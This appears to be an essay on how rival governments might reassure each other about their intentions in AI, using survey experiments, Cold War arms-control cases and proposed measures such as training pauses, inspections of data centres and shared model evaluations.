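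An authoritarian government might therefore be able to convince a democratic public that its commitments bind it. However, Takei and colleagues studied a threat, and people may not expect a leader to face the same consequences for breaking a promise of restraint. They also asked respondents directly how the leader's people would react, a question that an official reading a foreign speech might never consider.

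The political penalty for backing down can also change during a crisis. In experiments reported in Quek's *Untying Hands* (2022), counterthreats, reassurance and appeals to norms could reduce both public disapproval of backing down and the damage people thought it did to a country's reputation. Reassurance may thus be useful even when it reveals little about a rival's motives. If a leader has publicly promised to win an AI race no matter what, a friendly gesture from the rival could make it easier for that leader to slow down.

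### Kept and broken promises

A record of restraint can make a country's assurances more believable. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens to pressure US forces if it refuses.

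Two facts varied at random across respondents. Each read that either China or the United States was militarily superior in the region, and that China had either kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or later pressed Vietnam for more. Acting as policy advisers, respondents then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat, how likely it was to keep up the pressure even if it got the islands, and how firmly the United States should resist.

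| What respondents learned | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | +0.34 | No clear effect | −0.29 |

Cebul and colleagues found that greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so, which fits the argument that a state's promises become harder to believe as it moves towards dominance. A record of restraint increased belief in the assurance by more than superior power reduced it, and did not make the threat less believable. They found no sign that the benefit of such a record depended on which country was stronger.

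The effects were modest, though. A kept agreement raised average belief in the assurance from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, still only about the midpoint. Military superiority in one region is a much smaller advantage than a decisive lead in AI, and an earlier bargain over islands may be weak evidence of what a government would do with such a lead.

A China that pressed Vietnam for more had both gone back on an agreement and behaved aggressively, so the comparison leaves it unclear which of these respondents were reacting to. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two by holding the aggressive conduct constant. In a May 2024 survey, 1,515 Americans read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or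 Japan's to military restraint.

Learning of the broken commitment reduced belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. The share of respondents who said they were likely to believe those promises fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, average belief fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the 5-percentage-point drop in that share was not statistically significant.

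A rival thus lost more credibility than an ally for the same conduct. That gives a rival more reason to keep its word, but minor or disputed breaches could also do lasting harm. If a Chinese laboratory resumed work during an agreed pause, for example, Americans might judge it more harshly than a British laboratory that did the same.

People did not always want to punish the country for its lost credibility. Takei also asked about support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results for the two countries fell by a statistically significant amount, and these measures gave no evidence that China suffered more than Japan. Americans who no longer believed China's promises were still willing to cooperate with it on matters of common concern. This is encouraging for cooperation against a shared danger,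 but it weakens the penalty that is supposed to make promises believable.

Evidence is mixed on whether leaders face punishment at home for breaking peaceful promises. Levy and colleagues found in a 2015 survey experiment that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, and Quek reached a similar result in 2017. Takei and Paolino repeated the 2015 experiment in 2023 but could not reproduce its finding. Even the positive results concern promises to keep a country's own soldiers out of a war. The public might respond very differently to a president who broke a promise to a foreign rival to gain a lasting advantage in AI.

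### From students and voters to governments

Leaders may reason more carefully than undergraduates. Yoder and Haynes argue that this would strengthen their finding that intermediate stakes work best, since even students behaved as the theory predicts in that respect. It would also mean that the students' low rate of cooperation exaggerates how often governments would fail. However, the participants were mainly economics students, who are probably better than most people at strategic games. Their choices also did not change meaningfully over the session, so practice seems not to have helped.

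Cebul and colleagues make a similar argument about voters. Research on foreign-policy elites suggests that they are more patient than the public and better at considering an opponent's perspective, which should make them think harder about whether a rival will keep its promises. Cebul and colleagues found much the same results among the respondents who most resembled policy-makers. But respondents with similar education and attitudes still lack the experience of being responsible for a country's survival.

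That experience may make leaders harder to reassure. Takei and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. Leaders also seldom assess a rival by themselves. In a large experiment by a team that included Kertzer, groups that received new information changed their assessments of an adversary's resolve less than individuals did. If the same is true of assessments of motives, a committee of advisers or an intelligence agency might keep a first impression longer than the students at Purdue did.

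The experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Governments probably learn more from a costly act than from a trivial one, and probably believe a weak state's promises more readily than a strong one's. The 54 per cent peak in cooperation is much less likely to hold for cabinets, which face far larger losses than a student who risks a few cents. The surveys described here questioned Americans, so they cannot show how Chinese officials would interpret American restraint, which matters just as much for avoiding a race.

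None of these experiments used restraint in AI as the signal. Players in the laboratory game knew the exact odds of facing an expansionist, saw the other's first move without error and kept the same type throughout. Governments have none of these advantages, which suggests that reassurance between them would be harder. But the game also left out the risk that racing could bring disaster on both sides, and that shared danger should make security seekers more willing to cooperate. Researchers could test both effects by giving players only an unreliable report of the first move and adding a chance that defection wipes out everyone's winnings.

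## Reassurance attempts in the Cold War and since

The best-documented attempt at reassurance outside the laboratory is the series of concessions Mikhail Gorbachev made after becoming Soviet leader in March 1985. Kydd used these concessions to illustrate the theory of costly signals. Declassified papers now show much of what each side thought at the time.

Gorbachev faced deep distrust. In December 1985 President Reagan reported that the Soviet Union had broken a long list of commitments, from the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests to the ban on biological weapons. Reagan later repeated the list in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the US State Department.

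### The nuclear test moratorium, 1985–87

On 28 July 1985, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August. He announced the decision publicly on 29 July. The pause was to last until January 1986, or longer if the United States joined it. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, the Soviet pause lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

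The pause had a military drawback. In June 1986 a spokesman for the Soviet General Staff told Hungarian radio that a side that stops testing "falls significantly behind" one that continues. US government analysts collected this and similar remarks in an August 1986 report, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR – Gorbachev Speeches* folder. They noticed that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the pause to the Soviet public, but still concluded that the latest extension was designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

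Soviet records partly support them. In *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), a secret memorandum in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, seven senior officials wrote that the pause had been very important politically but that continuing it might harm Soviet security. They proposed to resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, and at roughly the old rate, to keep the political benefit. The Soviet Union thus made a real sacrifice, partly to pressure Washington.

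An expansionist Soviet Union would have lost some progress on new warheads by pausing its tests. But it could have resumed testing at any time, and it would have gained a great deal if the United States had stopped too, because the United States was modernising its nuclear forces while the Soviet programme had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a joint halt would prevent America from catching up. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme.

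Past Soviet conduct made Gorbachev's testing pause harder to trust. In a December 1985 statement held by the Reagan Library, the administration recalled that the Soviet Union had joined a testing pause in 1958 and ended it three years later with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. The way Gorbachev announced the new pause also aroused suspicion. Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, later explained that when Moscow did not expect agreement, it typically went public at the same time as it informed Washington.

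In December 1985, Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the pause in nuclear testing. According to Time, the administration had dismissed the proposal as propaganda but began to listen after this offer. It still refused, saying the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. Washington would probably have given the same answer to a rival it trusted, so its refusal is a poor measure of how much it distrusted Gorbachev.

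The moratorium did help revive talks about testing. The two countries visited each other's test sites in January 1988, ran a joint test-monitoring experiment later that year, and in 1990 ratified two older treaties limiting tests.

### Missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By June 1994, Americans had carried out 749 inspections at former Soviet sites, and Soviet and Russian inspectors had carried out 554 at American ones.

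Kydd's 2005 book treats the INF Treaty as Gorbachev's first important costly signal. An expansionist Soviet Union would have lost a large force built to threaten Western Europe, along with much of the secrecy around its missile bases. But it would also have gained from the removal of American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, so the unequal numbers of missiles destroyed exaggerate its net sacrifice.

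American intelligence agencies thought the treaty did not reduce the Soviet Union's ability to wage nuclear war. They saw Gorbachev's arms control policy as a ploy to weaken Western support for modernising NATO's weapons. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until late 1987, acknowledged that Gorbachev had agreed to exactly the treaty Reagan wanted, but denied that this showed any change in the Soviet Union's long-term aims.

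### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

In September 1987, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told US secretary of state George Shultz that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. Gorbachev confirmed it publicly in February 1988, and the withdrawal began that spring. Shultz believed the private assurance months before any troops left.

The CIA's *USSR: Withdrawal From Afghanistan* (1988), a joint estimate by several intelligence agencies, judged the Soviet decision to withdraw to be firm and put the chance of a delay or reversal at perhaps less than one in five. The agencies expected the Afghan communist government to fall soon after the troops left. They also expected the defeat to hurt Soviet prestige and make other client governments doubt Moscow's resolve. The same losses would have mattered more to an expansionist Soviet leadership, which would have had more use for clients and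 a fearsome reputation.

However, an expansionist might also abandon a war it was losing. The agencies attributed the decision to pessimism about winning and to the war hindering Gorbachev's plans at home and abroad. They expected the withdrawal to bring Moscow large public relations gains, especially in Western Europe. Shultz drew a stronger conclusion, because the withdrawal broke with the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to keep communist governments in power by force. He and others in the administration had understood the doctrine to mean "never letting go".

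### The troop cuts of December 1988

At the United Nations in December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops by January 1991, without asking for anything in return. The cuts included 240,000 troops west of the Ural Mountains, of whom 50,000 were in Central Europe. Moscow also announced that it would cut military spending by 14.2 per cent and arms production by 19.5 per cent over two years.

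An expansionist Soviet Union that made these cuts would have lost much of its ability to attack Western Europe at short notice. The CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989) forecast that the offensive power of Soviet and allied forces would decline into the mid-1990s, and that they could launch a large offensive deep into NATO territory only after general mobilisation. The report still identified economic recovery as the main purpose of the cuts. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency dissented, doubting that further large cuts were as likely as the other agencies implied.

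In an estimate completed less than three weeks before the speech, the agencies thought that Moscow could make significant political gains in Western Europe, at tolerable risk, by withdrawing some forces from Eastern Europe. An analyst who already expects a hostile government to make a concession will learn little about its intentions when it does.

The withdrawals were easier to judge than the announcement. The National Intelligence Council reported in an October 1989 memorandum, *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, that about half of the units and equipment promised for withdrawal had left Eastern Europe and that the reduction was real. It also reported that the remaining divisions were expanding their artillery battalions from 18 guns to 24 and might receive some 2,000 more armoured troop carriers. The Council expected a smaller, more modern force that was best suited to defence but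 could still mount limited attacks.

### Who changed their minds

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* compares how American leaders and intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions. The two groups saw the same events but reached different conclusions at different times.

| Observer | When the assessment changed | Main evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | Gradually from 1987, decisively in spring 1988 | The INF Treaty, the Afghan withdrawal, Gorbachev's domestic reforms and personal meetings |
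| Shultz | Over the same period | The same events, and dealings with Shevardnadze |
| Weinberger | Never | Gorbachev's continued commitment to communism |
| Intelligence agencies | Mid-1989 | The size and modernisation of Soviet forces |

Kydd's theory fits Reagan and Shultz best, since they changed their minds only after Gorbachev's concessions became costly. But Reagan also relied on evidence that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. He met Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as almost a friend. He was also impressed when people on lists he had given Gorbachev began to get permission to leave the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo therefore finds only moderate support for the idea that costly acts caused the change.

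The timing also limits what the troop cuts can explain. Reagan said in mid-1988 that calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" belonged to another era, about six months before Gorbachev announced the cuts. The cuts could still persuade others, including the new Bush administration, which had not made up its mind and ordered a review of foreign policy in early 1989. The National Intelligence Council's April estimate, *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (1989), may have influenced the administration's decision to test Gorbachev's words.

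In the April estimate, some analysts thought that Moscow wanted a breathing space and might return to its old behaviour once its economy recovered. Others thought it was redefining its interests, and cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan as a historic change. Both groups agreed on what to look for over the next two or three years, including real liberalisation in Eastern Europe, completion of the promised troop cuts and the conversion of arms factories to civilian production.

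### Whether economic decline forced the concessions

Gorbachev may also have acted as he did because the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. *The End of the Cold War*, a book chapter on the years 1985 to 1990, argues that neither side came close to trusting the other, and that the Soviet Union stopped competing for security because it could no longer afford to, while the United States kept competing. Zubok, however, considers Gorbachev's personality, reform agenda and "new thinking" about foreign policy at least as important as outside pressure in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*.

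A concession made out of financial need can still be informative, depending on how likely an expansionist with the same problems would have been to make it. Suppose an American official starts with a trust level of 0.2, meaning a 20 percent probability that the rival is a security seeker rather than an expansionist, and thinks a security seeker would cut its forces with a probability of 0.9. If an expansionist would do so with a probability of 0.1, the cuts raise trust to 0.69. If economic trouble raises the expansionist's probability to 0.5, the cuts raise trust to only 0.31.

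Four concessions of the weaker kind would together raise trust to 0.72 if each were independent evidence. They are not independent if the same economic crisis explains them all, because an official who thinks a shortage of money forced the first concession will expect the others and learn little from them. Repeated concessions are therefore most persuasive when no single ulterior motive could easily explain them all.

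The locations of the troop withdrawals provide some further evidence. Gorbachev withdrew troops from the places where they were most threatening, while a government that wanted only to save money could have disbanded units deep inside the Soviet Union and kept its best forces near NATO. However, the intelligence agencies could also explain this in economic terms. If Western voters felt safer, NATO governments would find it harder to increase military spending, and the Soviet Union would have less to match.

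Soviet decline explains Soviet behaviour better than it explains the change in American opinion. US defence officials believed in the late 1980s that Soviet military power was still growing, so a belief that Soviet forces were shrinking does not explain why Reagan and Shultz relaxed. The claim that neither side came close to trust may still be right about the two governments as a whole. Trust can rise from 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 and make agreements possible while officials still have good reason to maintain their defences.

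### The renunciation of biological weapons

President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons shows how badly a rival can respond to restraint. In November 1969, Nixon ended the American offensive programme, ordered its stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided for no routine inspections.

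The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that it set up in the early 1970s. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

The United States gave up less than it seemed to, because it could still deter attacks with nuclear weapons and many of its officials doubted that biological weapons were useful in war. An expansionist state in the same position might have made the same choice. Soviet officials also had no reliable way to check that the American programme had ended. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that until he visited American sites in 1991, he believed the programme was continuing in secret. If others in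 Moscow thought the same, Nixon's decision reassured them very little.

But better evidence might not have changed Soviet policy. If the Soviet government was expansionist, it could have seen a chance to get ahead once it knew the United States had stopped. The Soviet response fits both fear and opportunism, and the programme's secrecy prevented Washington from telling which it was. The renunciation succeeded as a step towards a treaty, but it seems to have failed as a means of reassurance.

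### The pledge not to destroy satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test five months earlier, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Such a test is very hard to hide, unlike work on biological weapons.

By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made the same promise, including Canada, Japan, Britain and all members of the European Union. But besides the United States, only Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and none of them joined. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the pledge. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

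The pledge to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests required the United States to give up little, since it had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and could keep its missiles. Even an expansionist United States might have wanted to stop the tests, because debris threatens American satellites as much as anyone else's. Russia and China objected that the pledge did not restrict developing or possessing such weapons, and they preferred a treaty that would ban weapons in space. Their votes do not suggest that they had become less suspicious of American aims.

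The pledge may do more to establish a norm than to reassure rivals. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson argues that further UN resolutions, regular reports and voluntary exchanges of information could make the pledge look more permanent. None of these steps would require an expansionist state to give up much more, though they would make breaking the pledge more embarrassing.

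### Visibility, cost and reversibility

These cases suggest that visibility is necessary for reassurance but far from sufficient. Washington could see that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear tests, and Moscow could see that the United States had stopped destroying satellites, but neither country gave up enough by pausing to reveal much about its motives. Inspectors could count destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty, and satellites could help confirm that tank divisions had gone home. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, which seriously limits the comparison. Daley warns that a state could quickly restart a military AI project it had closed, which suggests that closing one would resemble the test moratorium more than the INF Treaty.

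Bidgood and Revill advise governments seeking reciprocation from a rival to choose costly measures that are hard to reverse, and to act when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their weapons. They also recommend telling the rival privately before announcing a measure in public, to build trust. These recommendations draw on only three American and Soviet cases, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as rules.

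Even destroying weapons does not bind a state permanently. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, an accusation Russia denied. The missiles Gorbachev gave up were gone, but a later government with different aims could build new ones.

Easily reversible promises can still be useful. After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not be the first to deploy missiles of the banned ranges. It has since abandoned that promise, but Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor to the study, argues that it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. Rabia Akhtar draws a similar lesson from India and Pakistan, where unilateral steps have not always led to agreements but have gained time and made each side's behaviour more predictable in tense periods.

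## Possible AI signals: paused training, open training runs and shared evaluations

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could count missiles. There are few such objects to count in AI, so a government that wants to reassure a rival needs other evidence. It could hold back its own developers, let the rival see what they are training, or test AI systems together with the rival. The rival can infer motives from such an act only if an expansionist would lose more by it than a security seeker would, and if the rival can tell that it has happened.

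### *Decoding Intentions* and the work that followed

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, the first systematic treatment of costly signals in AI policy. Two papers had come close to the subject earlier that year. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (May 2023) described how calls for transparency spread as signals among companies, workers, governments and universities. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, where the proposals included sharing incidents, datasets and evaluations. *Decoding Intentions* sorts AI measures by the four kinds of cost that Quek distinguished. The last column below adds the question from Kydd's model.

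| Kind of cost | Examples from AI | Would it cost an expansionist more? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | Only if someone would punish a breach |
| Sunk | Licensing and registration rules, testing facilities | Probably not, since it also wants AI that works |
| Instalment | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centres | Yes, if its plans depend on secrecy |
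| Reducible | Models that are easier to interpret, investment standards, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems | Only if the design rules out an attack |

*Decoding Intentions* includes three case studies, including one on military AI and autonomous weapons and another on American support for "democratic AI", which builds human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology. CSET warns that this message could cause a rift with partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy, so a signal can harm its sender in unintended ways.

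The remaining case study covers companies that release large language models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a "system card", a document on the model's risks and safety tests. Researchers liked it, but it did less to convince others that OpenAI cared about safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors. Governments face the same difficulty, since a rival will judge a pause or a joint test alongside everything else the state is doing.

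Later writers have asked more of a signal than that it be expensive. Patell and Guest adopt the four kinds of cost but doubt that costs which merely convey information could distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one on its way to dominance. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, starts instead from what an outsider would need to know. The essay, written before the American election of November 2024, sets out four conditions:

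- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves take a dangerous model.
- Its statements about risks and precautions are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use the technology are also complete and accurate.
- It does not plan to harm others, and any change of plan would be visible early enough for them to respond.

The last condition addresses the type shift problem by requiring a warning if motives change. Brundage thought no pre-release test of a commercial model had come close to meeting the whole standard.

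### Pausing or capping training

To pause training, a government would have to define which training runs the pause covered, most simply by the amount of computation they use. It would then order developers to stop those runs on a certain date and announce when, or on what conditions, they could restart. Developers would save their unfinished models and put the chips to other uses. A cap, by contrast, has no end date and allows only training runs below a fixed size.

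A security seeker that pauses training loses time, some revenue and part of its lead. The disadvantage from a cap on training runs grows every year. If two countries start level and one caps its runs while the other's largest runs triple in size annually, the first country's largest runs will use a third as much computation as its rival's after one year and a ninth as much after two. An expansionist suffers all of these losses too, and may also lose the lead it was counting on to dominate others.

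The rival may find a pause hard to confirm. Even if a large training run is fairly visible, its end may not be, because the data centre's owners can switch the chips to serving customers and the site may use almost as much power as before. Researchers can also keep collecting data and designing better training methods during the pause.

A pause in training is easy to reverse, since developers can reload their saved models as soon as the government allows it. Announcing a pause gives away almost no secrets, but to verify it, a rival would need to see what the chips were doing, which may expose many.

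There is no public record of a government halting its own frontier developers to reassure a rival. Companies have sometimes chosen to delay their own models, but such delays are weaker evidence of what their governments want.

### A three-month pause, worked through

Suppose the leading state stops training for three months and loses exactly three months of progress, while its rival continues at the usual pace. A state that was six months ahead would still lead by three months, but one that was only a month ahead would fall two months behind.

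What the rival learns depends on how much each type of leader minds these changes. The values below are illustrative.

- The delay costs either type 1, in lost sales and later benefits.
- Each month behind the rival costs either type 3.
- An expansionist expects to dominate if it is at least four months ahead, and values this at 10. A security seeker gives it no value.
- If the pause convinces the rival that the leader has good intentions, the rival cancels a crash programme. This is worth 4 to either type.

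| Lead before the pause | Position after it | Cost to a security seeker | Cost to an expansionist | Who would pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months ahead | 1 | 1 | Both types |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead | 1 | 11 | Only a security seeker |
| 1 month | 2 months behind | 7 | 7 | Neither type |

With a six-month lead, a security seeker that pauses gives up 1 to gain 4, while an expansionist would give up 11 for the same gain. Only the security seeker benefits from pausing, so a pause distinguishes it from an expansionist.

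With a one-month lead, either type would lose more by pausing than it would gain from being trusted. A security seeker might still pause by mistake, perhaps because it thought it was further ahead. It would then be two months behind, and its rival would have no good reason to trust it more, because the pause would have set an expansionist back just as much. A two-week pause would be safer, but it wouldn't help the rival tell the two types apart either, because an expansionist with so small a lead has no dominance to give up.

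A very long lead causes the opposite problem. An expansionist that is 12 months ahead can pause, collect the reward and still dominate.

The result for the six-month lead is fragile. If developers used the pause to prepare and later made up two of the three lost months, the leader would still be five months ahead. An expansionist would keep its prize, so it would pause too. The same happens if the rival rewards the pause by stopping its own training for a month, which restores a four-month lead. As Haynes and Yoder found with strict reciprocity, a generous reply makes cooperation less revealing. The rival would learn more if it rewarded the pause another way, such as by giving notice of its own training runs.

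The rival may also not know the size of the lead. Suppose it has trust of 0.5 and thinks that leads of six and 12 months are equally likely. A security seeker would pause in either case, but an expansionist would pause only with the longer lead. A pause then raises trust to 0.67, compared with 1 if the rival knew that the lead was six months. Trust of 0.67 is enough for restraint in the basic stag hunt, where the threshold is 0.5, but not when the loss from restraining alone is 4, which raises the threshold to 0.8.

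The example also assumes that a small lead stays small. If AI systems speed up AI research, an expansionist might hope to turn a one-month lead into a four-month lead, so it would give up more by pausing than a security seeker would. But falling two months behind would then be more dangerous for a security seeker too, so a pause would be more informative and less likely. An expansionist that fears losing control of its own AI might pause for that reason alone, whatever its lead.

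### Giving up military uses

A government could also give up particular military uses of AI, such as letting a machine choose targets without human approval, while continuing to train models as before. It would write the limit into its military rules, withdraw any system that violated the limit and train its forces to operate without the uses it had given up.

Giving up military AI could be a real sacrifice. Yuan (2026) argues that militaries with more advanced AI have clear advantages, and points to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which killed many of the country's top leaders within hours. But the sacrifice would not fall mainly on expansionists, because software that finds targets for an attack can also help to detect one. A security seeker that gave it up would weaken its own defence.

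The limit would also be hard to verify. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. To prove the limit was real, a military might have to reveal its code, which could show an enemy how to defeat the system.

Governments have tried weak forms of reassurance. In February 2023 the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the United States to get its closest allies to join what was then a unilateral statement. By November, 30 other countries had joined. According to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, the declaration calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended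 ways, but it is not legally binding.

Even an expansionist wants to be able to switch off a malfunctioning weapon, so endorsing the declaration is weak evidence of benign aims. The same applies to the American and Chinese statement of November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, since hardly any leader would want to hand that power to a machine. The statement also leaves room for other uses of AI, and Yuan notes that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into their nuclear command and communication systems.

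A promise would reveal more about a state's intentions if it gave up something useful for conquest but nearly useless for defence. States have occasionally given up such advantages. Patell and Guest point out that the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability, even though this somewhat reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war. Clear cases are rarer in AI because most military software is useful for both conquest and defence.

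### Opening training runs to a rival

A government could let its rival see more of what its own developers are doing. The simplest step is to disclose how many advanced chips the country has and where they are. The government could also announce the date, size and location of each large training run in advance. The most intrusive step is to let inspectors check these statements at the data centres.

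Disclosure alone is ambiguous. A large total might reassure a rival that had feared a larger one, or it might frighten the rival into building more. An expansionist that is well ahead may want to publish its strength to discourage competitors, and a security seeker that is behind may want to hide its weakness. Brundage also notes that a military may sometimes prefer to look more threatening to deter others.

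Advance notice of training runs hurts an expansionist state more than a state with no such aims, because the expansionist loses surprise. However, a state could announce its commercial runs and conceal a military one. A rival can also infer little about a run's purpose from its size, so even from an honest notice it would learn how powerful a model might become but not how the government meant to use it.

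Notices are most informative when a government keeps sending them during a crisis. An article on the national security site Lawfare proposes exchanging data about military AI, citing missile launch notices as a precedent. Russia kept sharing information about its launches with the United States after invading Ukraine, under an arrangement from the Cold War. If it had stopped, that would have been a warning. Notices about AI training could work the same way, although a government might also stop sending them for an unrelated reason, such as a domestic quarrel.

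### How inspectors could check a training run

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors exempt computers that could not support a large training run, such as home computers, then confirm that nobody is using the rest for one. The paper describes rules against dangerous AI specifically as preferable, but it targets large runs because nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such rules.

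*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which inspectors would continuously monitor the chips at declared sites. Inspectors could measure power use, heat and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results matched, which would expose a false description of that work. The International Atomic Energy Agency also increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections of nuclear sites.

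Inspectors could look for hidden training runs by rerunning only a sample of jobs. If a government split a forbidden run into 100 jobs with false descriptions, and inspectors reran a random 5 per cent of all jobs, the chance of missing all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the run took only ten jobs, the chance of missing them all would be about 60 per cent. Sampling therefore catches long training runs much more reliably than short ones, and it cannot catch any run at a data centre that the government has not declared.

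Brundage argues that even if a state shows that its known projects are harmless, rivals will stay suspicious as long as it could have a large secret one, so governments also have to track chips. The essay suggests paying people anywhere in the world who report a hidden data centre, or a laboratory that deceives auditors about which model they are examining. This might work less well in a country that punishes informers harshly, and Brundage accepts that military whistleblowers could be in great danger.

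A rival would probably learn more from being allowed to send inspectors than from a pause or a promise about military uses. A state that seeks only security would lose some secrets to inspectors, but it would have no secret bid for power to hide. An expansionist state planning such a bid would have to abandon it, move it elsewhere or risk discovery. A government could expel the inspectors in a day, but the rival would keep what it had learned, and the expulsion would be a warning. Large training runs take a long time, so that warning could come before the new model was ready.

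The better inspections work, the less each side needs to know about the other's motives. If inspections made a secret training run nearly impossible, even an expansionist might accept them to gain the same access to its rival. The rival would learn nothing about its aims from this, but would still be safer.

Inspectors might learn which chips a country uses, how it connects them and how it guards them. A government considering sabotage could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Developers would also worry about revealing their models and training methods, which commercial competitors want as much as foreign armies do.

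Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, draw on arms control for a way to limit the sensitive information that monitoring exposes. The Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. In a data centre, the equivalent might be a meter that both sides have examined and that records power use but not the contents of any computation.

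Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without sharing all the evidence for it, and that governments could exchange information a little at a time as trust grew. Gradual exchange resembles Kydd's small first round and shares its weakness, which is that an expansionist can cooperate while the stakes are low.

No government has publicly let a rival's inspectors check its AI training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report on very large training runs, but only to the US government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments could use such a channel to report an accident without revealing anything about a planned training run.

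AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the difficulty of knowing whether others are keeping an agreement about AI. It proposes monitoring the ingredients of dangerous AI, as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. Chips are the obvious ingredient to monitor, but counting them is less helpful for judging motives, because a country with only peaceful aims may still want as many advanced chips as it can get.

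### Testing AI systems together

Governments have more practice with shared evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how safely they behave. Governments can exchange testing methods or results, or run tests together. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. A wider group of government bodies, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published the results of another in July 2025.

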